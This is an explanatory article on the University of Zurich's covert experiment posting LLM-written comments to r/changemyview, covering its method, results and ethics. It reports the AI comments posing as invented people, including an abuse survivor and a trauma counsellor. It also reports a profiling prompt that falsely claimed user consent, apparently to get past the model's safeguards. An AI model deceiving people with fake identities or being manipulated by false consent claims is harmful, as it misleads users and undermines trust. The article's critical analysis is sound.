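# The University of Zurich Reddit experiment on AI persuasion in r/changemyview

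## What the researchers did on r/changemyview

The University of Zurich Reddit experiment was a covert test of whether artificial intelligence can change people's opinions in ordinary online debate. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the university posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The comments were produced by large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can write and analyse prose. The people who read and answered the comments did not know that AI had written them, and the researchers had not asked them or the forum's moderators for consent. The researchers later reported that the AI comments had changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. In April 2025 the moderators made the experiment public. Users, Reddit itself and many scholars of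 online communities condemned it, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The university has declined to identify the researchers.

### The forum and its deltas

r/changemyview dates from January 2013 and had close to four million members at the time of the experiment. A discussion begins when a user, the original poster or OP, sets out a view and the reasons for it. Other users then reply. A direct reply to the post, or root-level comment, has to challenge at least one aspect of the view, while replies further down the thread may agree with it. If a comment changes the OP's mind, the OP answers with a delta (the character Δ) and an explanation of what changed. A bot confirms the award and keeps a public leaderboard. Moderators enforce the rules, which ask OPs to argue at reasonable length and to answer their challengers promptly. As Ho (2025) noted in the Washington Post,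 the rules also forbid undisclosed AI-generated content and bots.

Persuasion is usually hard to observe outside a laboratory because people seldom say that they have changed their minds or which argument persuaded them. On r/changemyview, users do both. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) collected some 20,000 discussions from the forum and explained why it is useful to researchers. Several people try to change the same person's mind about the same claim, so researchers can compare their arguments while much else stays constant. If one succeeds, the person who was persuaded identifies the argument responsible. Original posters also say they are open to persuasion, which makes successes common enough to study, although most do not change their views.

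AI companies noticed the same advantages in r/changemyview. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, a safety report on one of the company's models, includes a persuasion test built from existing posts on the forum. Models wrote replies to the posts, which OpenAI did not publish there. Human graders then scored the AI and human replies from 1 to 5, and OpenAI compared the scores.

Still, the delta is an imprecise measure of persuasion. *Change My View?* (2026), a more recent analysis of the forum, distinguishes between full reversals, modified views, and concessions, in which the OP grants a good point but otherwise keeps their view. A delta can mark any of the three, and smaller shifts may not earn one.

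*Can AI Change Your View?*, the Zurich researchers' draft paper, includes a lightly edited discussion in which an OP proposed paying teachers more if they taught subjects that schools struggle to staff. One commenter objected that a physics teacher earning more than an equally qualified English teacher would breed resentment, and received a delta. In a separate exchange, which touched on extra pay for specialists in the military, the OP awarded another delta for the suggestion that all teachers should earn more. The OP agreed with that suggestion, but it is unclear whether they still wanted to pay physics teachers a premium on top of the general raise.

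The forum's archive cannot show how a live original poster would react to an argument from a machine. The researchers wrote that earlier experiments on AI persuasion took place in controlled, artificial settings, many with paid participants who knew they were being observed. They wanted to run a field experiment in an ordinary setting, and r/changemyview already had a way to measure persuasion.

### From a new post to an AI reply

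The draft uses the post about teacher pay to show the steps from a new post to a published comment.

The models had gaps in their knowledge of recent events, and the earliest of their cutoff dates was in December 2023. The researchers therefore first had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet use web search to screen new posts and remove those that required later knowledge. This filter would exclude an argument about last week's election, for example, but keep a general one about teachers' salaries.

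A randomizer then put each surviving post into one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the model saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalization:** the model also saw guesses about the OP's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
- **Community Aligned:** the reply came from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment. The idea was to match the forum's style and unwritten norms.

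The researchers stratified the random assignment, grouping posts by topic and a standard readability score and then randomizing within each group, so that no condition would by chance get most of the posts on a subject where views are hard to change. All three conditions used AI, so the researchers used ordinary comments by other users as the human comparison.

If the teacher-pay post were assigned to the Personalization condition, another LLM would read the OP's last 100 posts and comments and fill in a profile. The instructions for this step appear in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The model had to choose among six age bands, three genders and five ethnic categories, label the person progressive, conservative or centrist, and name a city or country. It could also answer "unknown" to any of these. The prompt suggested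 using mentions of a first job to infer age, local sports teams to infer location, and the political forums a person frequented to infer politics. It also included the false statement that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The draft reports no check on whether the guesses were right, so it is unknown how often a "personalized" argument fit the person it addressed.

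The system then generated 16 candidate replies for each post. It used a combination of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for the Generic and Personalization conditions, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o for the Community Aligned condition.

Another LLM then judged the 16 candidates in a knockout tournament, comparing them in pairs and discarding the loser each time. Choosing a winner took four rounds and 15 comparisons. The OP therefore saw only the candidate that won the tournament, rather than a model's first attempt.

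A member of the team read each comment before it was posted to make sure that it contained nothing harmful or unethical. The team wrote no comments itself. A semi-automated account posted the winning comment after a random delay of between ten minutes and three hours, centred on about 15 minutes. That is fairly early in a discussion, which is an advantage. Among posts that attracted at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were about three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. In the teacher-pay illustration, the final reply begins with the claim that the OP's plan would make the teacher shortage worse.

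When the draft was written, the researchers had commented on 1,061 posts. They discarded those that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478 for analysis. The draft describes the experiment as still running. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives later totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas.

According to the researchers, no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. But a Reddit spokesperson told the trade publication Research Live, for its article *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Reddit also says it did not know about the research project behind them.

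### The comments and their invented authors

Much of what the accounts posted was ordinary for an online forum. The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) mentions comments on whether breed or owner explains aggression in pit bulls, on living with one's parents as an answer to the housing crisis, and on whether corporate diversity programmes were bound to fail. The reporter read dozens of the comments and found most of them reasonable.

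The problem was that the researchers' accounts posed as people who did not exist. In February 2025, under a post about sexual violence against men, one account published a first-person story of statutory rape. The narrator said he had been 15 and the woman 22, that she had targeted several other children, and that everyone had kept quiet. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces the comment in full, along with one that argued "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement and another whose narrator claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The moderators also found an account posing as a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse. The Decoder reports other invented personas, including a surrogate mother arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy, as well as doctors, lawyers and veterans.

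Some of the invented personas were elaborate. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted a comment on immigration whose narrator had a Hispanic wife, in-laws from El Salvador who had never voted Republican, and a father-in-law who received amnesty in 1993. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, also drew attention to a document of planned prompts that Raphael Wimmer had found. One prompt forbade the model to lie "about facts and real events" but allowed it to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". Under that rule, the model could invent the Salvadoran in-laws as part of a persona, but an original poster considering a comment about how immigrant families feel would surely have taken them as evidence.

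These invented personas are different from the Personalization condition, although press accounts tend to conflate the two. The personas described the supposed writer of a comment, while Personalization used a model's guess about who the OP was. The Decoder suggests that the personas belonged to the Personalization condition, but the public archive of comments can't confirm this because it does not record conditions.

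The human reviewers approved the personas and some startling opinions, including, according to The Decoder, a comment in favour of killing people born with severe disabilities. The researchers maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) provides the best available evidence on how typical the rape survivor and the Black opponent of Black Lives Matter were. Jaidka and Ahmed, communication researchers based in Singapore, analysed 1,532 comments from 33 of the accounts, using an archive that the moderators released with Reddit's permission. They had an LLM, Llama 3.3 70B, label each comment separately according to written definitions.

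The model classified 42.9% of the comments as adopting an identity, meaning that the narrator claimed in the first person to belong to a demographic group or profession, or to have lived through something such as emigration or military service. More of the comments, 64.7%, claimed direct personal experience, and only 3.9% cited formal credentials. The doctors and lawyers featured in the press coverage were therefore unusual, and the typical invented narrator was someone with first-hand experience. One archived comment defends the good sense of ordinary voters by citing construction workers the narrator had supposedly met. The model also classified 74.8% of the comments as citing a law, study, report or other external source.

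The labelling model also classed 46.1% of comments, some of them in the first group, as targeting an identity. Jaidka and Ahmed define targeting as a reference to characteristics of the person on the other side of the argument, but their published examples are much looser. The model marked "teenagers" in a comment about mental health diagnoses and "American tourists" in one about relations between the United States and Europe, though neither phrase necessarily describes the OP. The 46.1% is better read as the share of comments that mentioned a social group than as the share tailored to the OP's identity.

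A machine assigned the labels, and the human checks on them were uneven. Two annotators checked the labels for cognitive biases, which belong to another part of the study, on 400 instances. For identity, the authors reviewed 50 positive and 50 negative cases and saw no systematic errors. For claims of authority, they relied on an earlier validation of the same scheme. These checks are probably enough to trust the broad proportions, but less so the exact figures. The dataset's statistics also list five Reddit forums, where one would expect only one.

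The missing conditions matter more, because without them Jaidka and Ahmed could not test whether personalized comments targeted identities more often than generic ones, or whether the model trained on successful human comments told more personal stories. They also had no human comments from the same threads. They cite earlier work on the forum, which found that most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority, and conclude that the AI accounts wrote in a markedly different way. The contrast is large enough that some of it is likely real, but the human comments answered other posts, and Jaidka and Ahmed call a comparison within the same threads a priority for future work.

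### How the experiment came to light

According to the chronology in Jaidka and Ahmed's paper, the experiment had finished before the moderators heard of it, although the abstract describes it as "halted" after an ethical backlash.

On 17 March 2025 the researchers wrote privately to the moderators, revealing what they had done and asking to tell the forum's members about the deception. According to a moderator who spoke to The Atlantic, the researchers seemed surprised at how badly the moderators took the news. The moderators asked them to apologise and not to publish, and the researchers refused. The two sides corresponded for more than a month, during which the moderators also complained to the university, whose ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand.

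On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the experiment in a post that listed the accounts but withheld the researchers' names. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the post included a statement from the team, which apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to make the study necessary.

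On 28 April Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands.

The plan to publish was dropped before the end of the week. The university told 404 Media that the researchers had made this decision themselves. In a post to the forum, the researchers offered a "full and deeply felt apology" for the distress as well as the broken rule, which was all they had apologized for before. They also said that they had permanently stopped using the data.

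## Did the experiment show that AI persuades better than people?

The AI comments earned deltas far more often than human comments did, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It is less clear that the AI argued better, because the researchers compared AI comments selected from 16 drafts, many with an invented life story, with unselected comments from the forum's users. They also left more than half of the posts out of the analysis.

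### The researchers' case

The measure in *Can AI Change Your View?* is the persuasive rate, the share of comments that earned a delta. The researchers reported these results:

| | Persuasive rate | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among frequent commenters | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
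| Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

The confidence intervals show how much each figure could plausibly have varied by chance. Even the Community Aligned interval starts at 5%, above the human interval's upper limit of 3%.

An average over all human comments includes many careless ones, so the researchers also ranked the AI against individuals. They defined frequent commenters as users with at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment, and experts as frequent commenters who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The AI's personalized comments did better than about 98% of these experts, and the weakest AI condition did better than three in four of them. Changing the cutoffs made little difference. The forum's overall success rate in that earlier year did not differ significantly from the rate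 during the experiment.

The result held across topics and levels of readability, and when the researchers controlled for how early the AI commented. Their human baseline was generous in one respect, because they counted a root-level comment as a success if a delta appeared anywhere in the thread beneath it.

The researchers described LLMs as "surpassing all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness" and said the personalized comments were approaching thresholds that experts link to existential risks from AI. These are broad claims to base on 478 posts from one forum.

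### The posts that disappeared

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were still up. The deleted posts are unlikely to be a random sample. Posters who ignore challengers break the forum's rules and can have their posts removed, and posters who dislike the replies may delete their own. Neither group is likely to have awarded many deltas, so excluding their posts tends to raise the persuasive rate. This would not bias the comparison if the researchers had also excluded those posts from the human baseline, but they do not state whether they did. The baseline may also include human comments on posts that the AI never answered because they required knowledge of recent events, in which case the AI and the human commenters faced different audiences.

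Discarding the deleted posts could explain at most about two-thirds of the AI's lead over people. With about 159 posts in each condition, the reported rates imply about 70 deltas among the 478 posts, or 14.6% overall. In the worst case, the 583 discarded posts produced no deltas, and the human baseline already included comments on deleted posts. The AI's rate would then be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate of 2.7%. The Community Aligned condition would drop to about 4%, too close to the human rate to distinguish from it with this many posts.

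The Decoder's totals of 137 deltas and 1,783 comments give a rate of 7.7%, and much of the difference from the headline figures probably comes from how comments were counted. The researchers counted one observation per surviving post. The Decoder's comment total seems to include comments on deleted posts, and since it exceeds the number of posts by 722, it probably also includes follow-up replies or comments made after the draft. If an account replies three times in one thread and the third reply wins a delta, the researchers' method gives one success out of one, while a plain count of comments gives one out of three. The 7.7% also includes the weaker Community Aligned condition, and it is hard to compare with the human 2.7%, which leaves out replies further down the thread.

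### An uneven contest

A human commenter usually writes one reply, unpaid, in whatever time they have. In this experiment, that reply was competing with the best of a model's 16 drafts. This is a reasonable test of what an automated system can do on a forum, since a propagandist could easily generate 16 drafts too. But it can't show that a model's argument is better than a person's. For that, the researchers would have needed to post the model's first attempt, or let people write several drafts and submit the best. The comparison with experts partly addresses this problem, because someone with 30 deltas presumably takes care over a reply.

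The invented biographies are a harder problem. Most of the comments Jaidka and Ahmed studied claimed direct personal experience. The AI could invent a suitable story for every post, while an honest person can only tell one that happened to them. An OP who awards a delta to a supposed surrogate mother may be persuaded by her reasoning or by the belief that she knows what surrogacy is like. The researchers never required the model to argue without an invented past, so their data can't separate the two.

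Deltas also don't show how long a change of mind lasts. The researchers reported no later check on whether OPs still held their new views, and an argument that wins a polite acknowledgement may have no effect a few days later. Deltas awarded to people have the same weakness, so it casts more doubt on how much the AI changed minds than on whether it persuaded better than people did.

Alpert and Adams (2025) argue in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that the study lacked controls for bots and trolls, and that the AI may have been persuading other AIs. Some of the original posters could well have been bots. But human commenters answered posts on the same forum, so bots would widen the gap between AI and human commenters only if they rewarded AI comments more readily than human ones. Alpert and Adams offer no evidence that bots did this, and they don't estimate how many bots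 there were.

Given these limitations, the experiment supports a narrower finding than the one in the draft paper. A system that could choose among candidate replies and invent its credentials earned deltas more often than ordinary commenters, though probably by less than the paper's headline ratio.

### Did personalization help?

The Decoder reported that the personalized AI had the highest persuasive power. In the sample it did, by 1.2 percentage points over the generic version. With about 159 posts per condition, the standard error of that difference is

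√(0.180 × 0.820 / 159 + 0.168 × 0.832 / 159) ≈ 0.043.

The 95% interval runs from about −7 points to nearly +10. Personalization may have lowered the success rate, left it unchanged, or raised it by more than half. The study was far too small to tell. The researchers would have needed more than 15,000 posts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of 1.2 points. In total, that is more discussions than Tan and colleagues' whole archive of the forum contains.

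More surprisingly, the Community Aligned comments, written by a model further trained on comments that had earned deltas, earned deltas at a rate 7.8 percentage points below the generic comments. This time the interval, from about half a point to 15 points, just excludes zero. Imitating the forum's successful commenters may have made the AI less persuasive. Alternatively, the gap may be due to the choice of models, since the fine-tuned version used only GPT-4o while the generic comments came from a mixture of three models.

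The researchers had some reason to expect personalization to matter. They cited Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), who studied whether personal information about an opponent would help in debates between people and GPT-4. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), the published version had 900 participants and found that GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading its opponent than a human without it. The 64.4% "success rate" that appears beside this number seems to be the same result in another form, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4%. This comparison both replaces a person with an AI and adds personal information, so it can't show how much the information contributed.

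Later work suggests that tailoring AI arguments to individuals has a small effect. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, in which more than 42,000 people discussed political topics with 19 models. The conversations moved attitudes by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Models that gave more facts persuaded better, but tailoring answers to people's attitudes and demographics "did not do very much". *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) also reports research in which highly customized messages did no better than a single basic argument. The Zurich figures are compatible with both findings but add little to them.

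### Whether anyone noticed

The users said nothing about AI authorship, and the researchers took this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But Reddit said it had already identified most of the accounts, which seems to contradict them. Alpert and Adams report that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, and quote its chief legal officer as saying that the company detected "many of these fake accounts".

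Both sides can be right, because a reader sees a comment and perhaps a user's history, while a platform can also look for technical links between accounts. Reddit's safety teams search for inauthentic accounts in general, so the removals don't show that anyone recognised the writing as a machine's. The users' silence is also weak evidence that they suspected nothing. People who suspect a comment can ignore it or vote it down without saying so, and the researchers did not survey them. The deltas do show that many original posters took the comments seriously.

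Reddit's record of catching accounts is more reassuring if it caught them early, because an account caught after months of commenting has already reached most of its audience. Alpert and Adams note some confusion over the order of events. Reddit apparently did not catch the other 13 accounts.

### Expert persuaders and everyday chatbots

Better evidence on whether AI is more persuasive than people came in June 2026 from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes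 of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, the AI raised charitable giving from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

In live text conversation, AI persuades better than people, including skilled debaters. The reason appears to be volume. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across conditions, persuasion tracked the number of checkable claims in a conversation more closely than the number of accurate ones. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, an AI that had to persuade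 without evidence or reasoned counterargument was also much less effective.

A forum should reduce this advantage, because people there can spend an hour on a reply and make it as long as they like. Yet the Zurich researchers reported a success rate up to six times that of human commenters. Deltas and attitude scales are too different for a direct comparison, but the large ratio may be due in large part to casual human commenters and the missing posts. The invented biographies may have mattered less than one might expect. Among the human persuaders in the June study, those who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. A false claim of first-hand knowledge could still persuade readers in the same way a fact does.

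Unlike the Zurich researchers, Hackenburg and colleagues also followed up with their participants. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

Their participants were paid to sit through a conversation. In November, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reported on persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. The study randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times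 as much. On a two-way policy question, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an argument. The conclusion carries some weight because Kalla co-wrote *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that LLMs outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

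Kalla's stealth chatbot, though, hid that it was trying to persuade anyone, and it had to wait for the subject to come up. The Zurich accounts hid that they were machines, but everyone on r/changemyview knew that root-level comments were meant to persuade. In this respect the subreddit is much closer to Kalla's open conversation, so it would be a mistake to read the stealth result as a failed replication of Zurich.

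People who post on r/changemyview are also unusually willing to hear arguments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for two steps in persuasion, receiving a message and then accepting it. Someone who posts on r/changemyview has invited the arguments, but elsewhere most attempts fail at the first step. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterms whose texting chatbots got a response from 1.7% of the voters they targeted. An 18% success rate among people who requested a debate is therefore a poor guide to how the same comments would affect people scrolling past them.

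### A design that would settle the question

A better experiment on the forum would recruit original posters who agree in advance to receive some replies from AI, without knowing which ones. Participants in the June study similarly consented to the research without being told whether their partner was a person. Researchers would randomly assign each new post a comment from either an AI or a skilled human recruit, with the same delay, length limit and number of drafts for both. Some AI comments would include no invented biography, so that researchers could measure how much the biographies add. The posters would rate their agreement with their original view before the discussion, after it and several months later, and the analysis would include every post, even deleted ones.

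The warning could distort the result. In the conspiracy study, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot was less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues, by at least two points on each, when people saw its persuasive purpose and actual instructions before the chat. A label alone had a small effect. A warning on the forum would probably work more like the label, because r/changemyview users already know that commenters are trying to persuade them and would learn only that some commenters are AI. The volunteers might still differ from the forum's other users, particularly if the people who most dislike AI comments declined to sign up.

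## Could the deception be justified?

Ethicists sometimes accept research that lacks consent or even deceives participants, so secrecy alone does not make the Zurich experiment unethical. But the experiment met few of the usual conditions for such research. The researchers could reasonably argue that earlier studies had not answered their exact question. Their case for letting a model pose as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor was weak, and they had almost no case for bypassing the moderators.

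### The researchers' defence

In a message that appears in the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) quotes their fuller explanation to users, which argued that experiments with consent lack "ecological validity", meaning that the results may not carry over to ordinary life. People may behave differently when they know that someone is trying to persuade them, and a propagandist would not warn them.

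The rest of the defence was about harm. The researchers called r/changemyview "an ethical scenario" because original posters ask for arguments against their own views. A member of the team reviewed every comment. The accounts posted 10 to 15 times a day on a forum that averages about 7,000 posts. The researchers told users that the comments had earned more than 20,000 upvotes. They also said that malicious actors could use the same technology. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they said their work could help communities protect themselves.

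The pseudonymous blogger defenderofthebasic sympathized with that last argument in an open letter to the researchers, *We can do cultural engineering openly, ethically, and sustainably*. The blogger agreed that it is dangerous for people who manipulate the public in secret to know more than those who publish their results, but objected to the deception because each covert study makes people less trusting and the next study harder.

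In *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, Trott asked why, if AI persuasion is dangerous enough to justify breaking a forum's rules, we should assume that this instance of it "did little harm", as the researchers maintained. The researchers can reasonably answer that the danger depends on scale and intent, and that a dozen comments a day on a debating forum is far from an election campaign. But this addresses only the harm to society, and an account posing as a survivor misleads the original poster just as much whether a scientist or a propagandist runs it.

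### The moderators' case

The moderators' basic objection was that OPs had invited arguments from other people but had not agreed to take part in research. The OPs had not agreed to be profiled either. The posts that the researchers fed to the profiling model were public, but users had written them in separate conversations and had no reason to expect anyone to use them together to guess their ethnicity and politics. The researchers falsely told the model in its instructions that the users had consented, which Trott presumes was a way around its safeguards.

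They also argued that an experiment like this harms the community as well as the individuals in it. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab and moderates another large Reddit forum, explained how in *Engaging with Online Communities*, a CITI Program podcast interview. A good reply takes a long time to write, and people have less reason to bother if they suspect that a bot can produce a similar one instantly. They also have less reason to start a discussion if they suspect that the replies come from bots. Gilbert also cited the work that the scandal created for volunteer moderators and the harm to groups that the accounts impersonated. For example, a reader may have come away with a false impression of what some Black people think about Black Lives Matter.

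Research ethics has traditionally focused on individual consent. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may also need to require consultation with communities and prohibit researchers from impersonating identities in places meant for deliberation.

The moderators were open to research in general. They told 404 Media that they had helped more than a dozen academic teams, and one told Retraction Watch that the unacceptable step was manipulating members, rather than observing data. But they overstated their case when they said that no researcher could experiment on random members of the public in any other context. Ethics committees can waive consent, and the dispute is about when they should do so.

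### Hurst's five tests

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, described the conditions she would have checked in an interview with a Swiss research magazine, Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*:

- The study exposes people only to the kinds of risk they face in daily life.
- No other scientific method can answer the question.
- The likely gain in knowledge is worth the loss of consent.
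- Researchers debrief the participants as soon as possible, explain the reasons and let them withdraw their data.
- The people responsible for the community give permission.

Most of Hurst's conditions are standard. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists the American conditions for waiving consent: minimal risk, no adverse effect on participants' rights and welfare, research that would be impracticable if consent were required, and further information for participants afterwards where appropriate. Those rules did not bind researchers in Zurich, but they are similar to Hurst's, which mainly add the community's permission.

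The result of the risk test depends heavily on the comment. People who post on r/changemyview meet blunt disagreement every day, and presumably some invented anecdotes, so an AI comment about pit bulls adds little risk. Hurst was concerned that a comment might humiliate someone or revive a trauma. She thought the study was probably no longer low-risk once it used a fake trauma therapist, since people do not share traumatic events in everyday life.

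On this forum they sometimes might, especially under a post about sexual violence. But that makes the invented survivor more troubling, because a real survivor could reply with their own story, believing the other person would understand.

Human review of the comments was a limited safeguard. Trott notes that the researchers' registered plan allowed them to check a comment "before or shortly after" it appeared, so the original poster could have read it before it was checked. The researchers later said that a person had reviewed and posted every comment, so late checks may never have happened. The plan, which Munger quotes in *do not worry about ethical implications*, also called for deleting any comment that mentioned its AI origin, so the review meant to protect users also helped hide the use of AI from them.

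Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, rejected the "low risk" label and cited the users' reaction as evidence of harm. The researchers always intended to disclose the experiment, so they should have counted users' distress at the disclosure among its risks, even if the comments themselves caused none.

The researchers could have reduced the risk with little effect on the experiment. Few of the comments cited formal credentials, so a ban on fake professionals would have changed only a small share of them. A ban on invented victims of abuse would have prevented the worst cases.

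### Was there another method?

The moderators preferred the offline test in the o3-mini system card, in which human evaluators graded AI and human replies to archived posts. OpenAI used 3,000 of these evaluations to calculate the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one. The probability was roughly 80 to 90% for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini.

Nobody in OpenAI's test had to change their mind. One example is a post arguing that guests should take their shoes off by default. An evaluator who doesn't care about shoes indoors can give a rebuttal the top score for persuasiveness without revising any belief. The original poster, who does care, never sees the rebuttal. The test also has no back-and-forth, and it can't show whether an original poster would believe an AI's claim to personal experience or whether a platform would detect the AI account.

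The Zurich researchers recorded awards from the people who held the views, while OpenAI recorded grades from third parties, so the two studies' results could differ even if everyone knew about the AI. Munger, who has run online field experiments for nearly a decade, therefore went too far in calling them the same experiment and attributing any difference in results to the users' belief that they were talking to humans.

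The offline test was therefore no substitute, but there were other alternatives. On 10 February 2025, while the Zurich accounts were still active, another team ran the main study in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). People took a quiz while a human or an AI tried to influence their answers. They had consented after reading about the study's purpose and risks, and at the end the researchers told them whether they had faced a human or an AI. Participants also gave informed consent in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and in the three studies in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025).

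Researchers can obtain consent even when the content is worse than anything in the Zurich plan. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued for conspiracy theories. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and that the information might be inaccurate, and everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy received a corrective debriefing before leaving.

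The researchers' best reply is that all these people knew they were in a study. An OP on r/changemyview did not, and might read less carefully or trust more readily. This is a gap in the evidence, though a narrower one than the researchers suggested. They wanted to observe people "unaware of persuasive attempts", but OPs on this forum expected persuasion, even though they did not know about the AI or the research.

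Researchers can also disguise a study's purpose without hiding the study. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* quotes Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, psychologists in Ireland who study misinformation, who argue that some research would be impossible if participants knew its exact subject. They give the example of telling people that a study of fake news is about news consumption in general. Participants still know they are taking part in research. The Zurich team could have recruited OPs for a study of online debate and revealed the AI afterwards.

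Sen and colleagues draw stricter standards from medical challenge studies, in which doctors deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a disease. Under those standards, researchers should document failed attempts to use other methods. The Zurich draft criticises artificial experiments but describes no attempt to run a version on the forum with participants' consent.

### Was the knowledge worth it?

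Gilbert doubted that the deception was justified. Laboratory studies had repeatedly found LLMs persuasive, and she had not heard a convincing account of what a field experiment would add. Christian Tarsney of the University of Texas at Austin told The Atlantic that the experiment's general finding matched the laboratory results.

Still, nobody could be sure in advance that the results on Reddit would match those from the laboratory. Laboratory effects can shrink outside the laboratory, as they did in Kalla's eight-week chatbot experiment, and a test on a live forum has some value even when it confirms what people expected. The researchers had good reason to say that such evidence was scarce.

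The experiment's design was poorly suited to producing the knowledge that might have justified the deception. Dominique Sprumont, president of the research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that the project's scientific quality was "more than dubious" and that "bad science is bad ethics". His point fits two features of the experiment well. The invented life stories were among its most objectionable parts and also made the results less clear. The profiling intruded on users' privacy for a comparison too small to be informative. A version without either would have been less harmful and easier to interpret.

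Trott agreed that the problem was important, but pointed out that this didn't replace a cost-benefit analysis. The researchers needed to show what this experiment would add and why that outweighed its downsides.

### Telling people afterwards

The researchers have a fair defence for not debriefing users sooner. If they had debriefed each OP as soon as a discussion ended, the news would have spread and ended the experiment. Once it was over, they asked the moderators for a debriefing. The moderators held back the announcement for more than a month to give the university time to answer their complaint. An OP who had encountered one of the accounts in November learned of the experiment about five months later, and the researchers were responsible for only part of that delay.

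A public announcement also misses anyone who has left the forum or doesn't happen to see it. Gilbert argued that researchers who can send AI comments to users in bulk can also send them an explanation and a chance to withdraw their data, which she said the Zurich users never got. The researchers later decided to stop using the data, which protected users from further analysis but did not inform anyone.

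The disclosure also did not correct any false beliefs. An original poster who had changed their mind because of a story about a fictional father-in-law needed to know which comment was made up. The moderators left the comments in place at first so that people could check, but they listed only the accounts that were still active. Within days, 404 Media reported that hundreds of the comments had disappeared overnight. Gilbert also questioned whether debriefing works on people who never knew they were in a study, and called for research on how to do it ethically.

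### Asking the moderators

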